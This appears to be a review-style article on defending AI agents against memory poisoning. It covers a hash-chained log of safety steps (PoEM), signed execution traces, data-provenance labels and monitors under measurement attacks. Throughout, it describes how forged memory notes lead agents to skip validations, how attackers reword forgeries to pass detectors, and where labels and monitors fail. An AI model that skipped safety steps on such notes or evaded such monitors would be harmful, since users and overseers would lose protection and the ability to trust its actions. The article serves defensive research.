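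With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on an agent that imports medical records. It succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Those two agents also saw search results or product listings, which competed with the forged notes.

Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, mainly scores the wording of each entry on five signals, such as whether it claims more earlier runs than the memory contains. It cut the three success rates to 0%, 6% and 0%, and rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But it gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the signals and reworded the entries.

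### From a claim to an event

PoEM's log has one event for each safety step that the agent carries out. Event i contains the action a_i, the subject x_i, the step number s_i, the previous event's code p_i and its own code m_i:

m_i = HMAC_k(a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ p_i), where p_i = m_{i−1}

The symbol ‖ means the fields are joined end to end. HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a text and a secret key k, and nobody without the key can feasibly compute the right code. Each code depends on the one before, so an outsider can't alter, insert or reorder events without breaking the chain. Only the trusted software that carries out the agent's actions holds the key, and it adds an event exactly when a safety step runs.

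PoEM steps in when the agent proposes to skip step S for subject x:

- if the chain is intact and contains an event with action S and subject x, let the agent skip the step;
- otherwise, run S.

Suppose a hospital's agent must validate each source of patient data before importing from it. Its log contains validations of sources A and B. A compromised plugin writes a false note in the agent's memory that source C has been validated. When asked to import from C, the agent retrieves the note and proposes to import the data without validating C. PoEM recomputes the codes and finds the chain intact, but it finds no validation of C in the log, so the trusted code validates C before the import. The note's wording makes no difference because PoEM never reads it.

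PoEM also runs the step if the chain is broken, so a damaged log can cause a repeated check but never a missed one. An attacker with access to the stored file could delete the latest events and leave a shorter chain that still looks intact, but this can only remove evidence that would justify skipping a step.

The event has no field for the result, which is a more serious gap. If the trusted code also logs validations that fail, a failed validation of C would justify skipping the next one. A developer would have to either log only the validations that pass or record each result and check it.

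### What the experiments measured

Rahman and Kim tested PoEM on three models from 2024 and three tasks based on those in the FARMA study. An attack counted as successful if the agent acted safely with a clean memory and unsafely with a forged one. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Overt forgeries that succeeded | Reworded forgeries that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
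|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, reproduced | 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Outlier detection | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Always run the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Results on GPT-4o-mini were almost the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, reworded forgeries succeeded only 44% of the time without a defence. Rahman and Kim conclude that the threat grows with a model's ability, because a more capable model is better at picking up the hint that a check has already been done. But they tested only three models, two of them from the same family, which is weak evidence for a trend.

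PoEM's 0% held in 300 trials with reworded forgeries on each model, but it follows directly from the design. No forged claim had a matching event in the log, so PoEM overrode every skip. It raised no false alarms because every legitimate skip in the test did have a matching event. If a person or another system had done the check, the claim would be true but the log would contain no matching event, so PoEM would repeat the check. The experiments confirm that the code works as designed, but they don't measure how often a real agent would have a good reason to skip a step that isn't in its log.

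The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to ignore the agent's memory and skip any step already in the log. This would stop the same forgeries and save about as much work, so it's unclear what the memory adds to the decision.

The reproduced SENTINEL rejected a third of legitimate operations, although the original rejected no genuine entries. The new test used three styles of genuine note, and SENTINEL rejected the notes written like an audit log, which resemble forgeries. Without a defense, the attack was also stronger than in the original study and succeeded every time on all three tasks with overt forgeries.

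Rahman and Kim then had an LLM write forged notes, giving it SENTINEL's list of signals and feedback on each attempt. PoEM stopped all the notes that fooled the agent, while SENTINEL stopped none of them. They also tried three attacks on PoEM itself, all of which failed: adding an event to the log without the key, relying on a validation of a different source, and claiming that the source was exempt from validation. The first two worked against a simplified version that checked only whether the step had ever run. The third fails because PoEM reacts to the skipped validation regardless of the agent's reason for skipping it.

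The check takes about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 events in the log, or 0.12% of the time one LLM call takes. With 100,000 events it takes 150 milliseconds, because PoEM verifies the whole chain each time. It could instead record how far it had already checked and verify only new events.

PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it. If nobody has connected e-mail sending, a forged note can still get the agent to send records to the wrong address. An event also justifies skipping the check indefinitely, even if the data later change. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses a related problem in agents that cite sources. A valid execution record can be moved to a different claim or a newer version of a document, so the paper's receipts tie each claim to one run and one version of its source. PoEM could similarly use a hash of the data as the event's subject,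 so that changed data would have no matching event.

### Reading the log and writing to it

PoEM's attacker can neither read the log nor write to it, but the defence depends almost entirely on the attacker being unable to write. An attacker who could read every event would see that nobody has validated source C, which they already knew, and still couldn't add a validation. At most, they would learn which sources have an old validation on record, and therefore where altered data would escape a new check. An attacker who could write valid events could back up any forged note without reading the log.

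PoEM's only secret is the key k, which must stay secret because HMAC uses the same key to create codes and to check them. If PoEM used digital signatures instead, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create, a company could publish the log and lose little security. By contrast, an attacker who learns a probe's weights or the keyed monitor's secret direction can search for inputs that pass.

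The log provides evidence that distinguishes a true note from a forged one, even when their wording is identical.

### Signed traces of whole tasks

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a digitally signed record of everything an agent does, including its safety steps. The system comes from the company AlphaBitCore and is separate from the one with a similar name. Each task has a "contract" that lists what the agent may do. A gateway allows or denies each action the agent proposes, and a separate component, the only one with credentials for making changes, carries out the allowed actions. Before a change takes effect, a recorder must sign the event and link it to the previous one with a hash.

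A validator accepts the resulting trace only if it is well formed and passes five checks:

1. The gateway authorised the task under a valid contract.
2. The gateway allowed each change, within the contract's scope.
3. No change followed from a denied action.
4. All the signatures and links are correct, and the events are in order.
5. Each event matches the recorded inputs and settings needed to replay it.

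Rhodes and Kang prove that an agent can break the rules and still produce a passing trace only if someone forges a signature, someone finds two inputs with the same hash, or the deployment fails, for example by letting a change bypass the recorder. Cryptography makes the first two very unlikely, but the third depends on how well the company guards its credentials. In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the validator rejected every altered trace and every trace that bypassed the gateway. Rhodes and Kang say that this result also follows from the design. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run.

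This record is much more complete than PoEM's, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the forged validation note. The five checks show that the agent was allowed to do what it did, so an agent that skips validation and then makes a permitted import leaves a valid trace, unless the gateway's policy requires validation first. Rhodes and Kang warn that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the record of those actions will still be valid.

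*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses signed records to catch a model's own mistakes. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. If the model claims that a search returned five results but the receipt records three, the system detects the mismatch.

### Labels for the origin of data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both introduced in 2025, record where data came from. Unlike detectors that look for planted instructions in a model's activations, they don't have to recognise an attack.

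Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain CaMeL's design in *CaMeLoT*. One LLM sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. A second LLM, which can't use tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and write to him. An instruction planted in the channel can change the address, but it can't add a step to the plan. A policy can then block the e-mail if the address's tag shows an untrusted source.

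Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, whose labels can separate reading from writing. One label lists who may read a piece of data, and another lists who may have written it. When the agent combines x and y, the labels become

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ann, Bea and Carl can read and write x, and Bea, Carl and Dan can read and write y. Only Bea and Carl may read data that combines x and y, but any of the four may have influenced it. One FIDES policy blocks consequential actions that untrusted data may have influenced. Another stops the agent from sending data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

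In AgentDojo's four simulated settings, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. But FIDES also completed far fewer of the harmless tasks, about 50% averaged over the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. It did better with the stronger model o1.

Labels work only while they stay attached to the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that labels can get lost when one CaMeL agent gives a task to another, because the second agent treats the whole message as a trusted instruction, including any untrusted text the first agent put in it. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded once agents had to send untrusted data through a separate channel. Without CaMeL, most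 of the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack.

Labels can also disappear between sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a case where one session stored untrusted data in memory and a later session used it in a report. FIDES couldn't connect the two because its labels were lost when the first session ended. *MemLineage* (2026) therefore stores the label with the memory entry. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) does the same, and also blocks outgoing messages in any session that has retrieved an untrusted entry.

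Stored labels would help against the forged validation note only if the attacker couldn't choose them. In Karamchandani and colleagues' attack, the plugin marked its entries as the agent's own, and SENTINEL's origin check accepted them. Even a correct label only shows who wrote the note, so a policy based on it could reject a true note from the plugin and accept a false one that the agent wrote by mistake. PoEM instead checks whether the validation happened.

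### Real measurements of staged conditions

An accurate log can still mislead, because the attacker may have arranged the events it records. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes this problem in mobile phone networks. An AI controller distributes load between cells, and a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller when the load gets too close to a limit. Both rely partly on reports from phones. An attacker who owns some of the phones can deliberately create heavy traffic and report it truthfully. The reports have valid signatures and correct numbers, but the network is responding to demand the attacker created.

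Something similar could happen with PoEM. If an attacker submits false patient data in the right format, the agent validates the file, and the log correctly records that it did.

In Al-Eryani's simulation of such an attacker, the monitor detected the true load and switched controllers when it should have. The network stayed within its limits with up to two extra sessions per period, but exceeded them with five because the load was more than the verified controller could handle.

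Al-Eryani's theorems concern a different attacker, who falsifies the measurements themselves. Suppose this attacker controls q of the monitor's channels, and the monitor doesn't know which ones. If the measurements are otherwise free of noise, a monitor that intervenes only when the load leaves a set range can guarantee safety exactly when

the channels left after removing any 2q of them still determine the safety-relevant state of the network.

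The number is 2q because the monitor has to rule out two competing explanations, each of which assumes a different set of q channels is false. Suppose two sensors measure the same load, one of them may be false (q = 1), and the safe limit is 1. If they read 0.4 and 1.3, the monitor can't tell whether the network is safe. A third sensor resolves this because the two true readings agree. Removing any two of the three sensors still leaves one that gives the load, while removing two from the original pair leaves none. The "only if" half of the theorem also assumes that the AI controller can push the network into the hidden unsafe state. With noise, the condition is no longer sufficient, but it is still necessary.

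Adding one measurement that the attacker can't falsify can greatly increase the number of false reports a monitor can tolerate. Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with six channels of phone reports and some counters inside the base stations. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one false phone channel. With three, it could tolerate false reports on all six, because the counters alone determined the state of the network. PoEM's log has a similar role, since the agent can use it to find out whether a safety step ran while ignoring everything in its memory about that step.

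A monitor that reads only agents' messages has no separate log to check them against, and it can fail if the attacker controls even one channel. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores five agents by how well their reports match what the others expect. When a single agent made an error, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the attacker falsified the measurements behind the reports, all the agents drew correct conclusions from the false data and agreed with one another. No score fell below 0.48, even as the load went far past the limit. Forged memories that cite one another get past outlier detection in much the same way.
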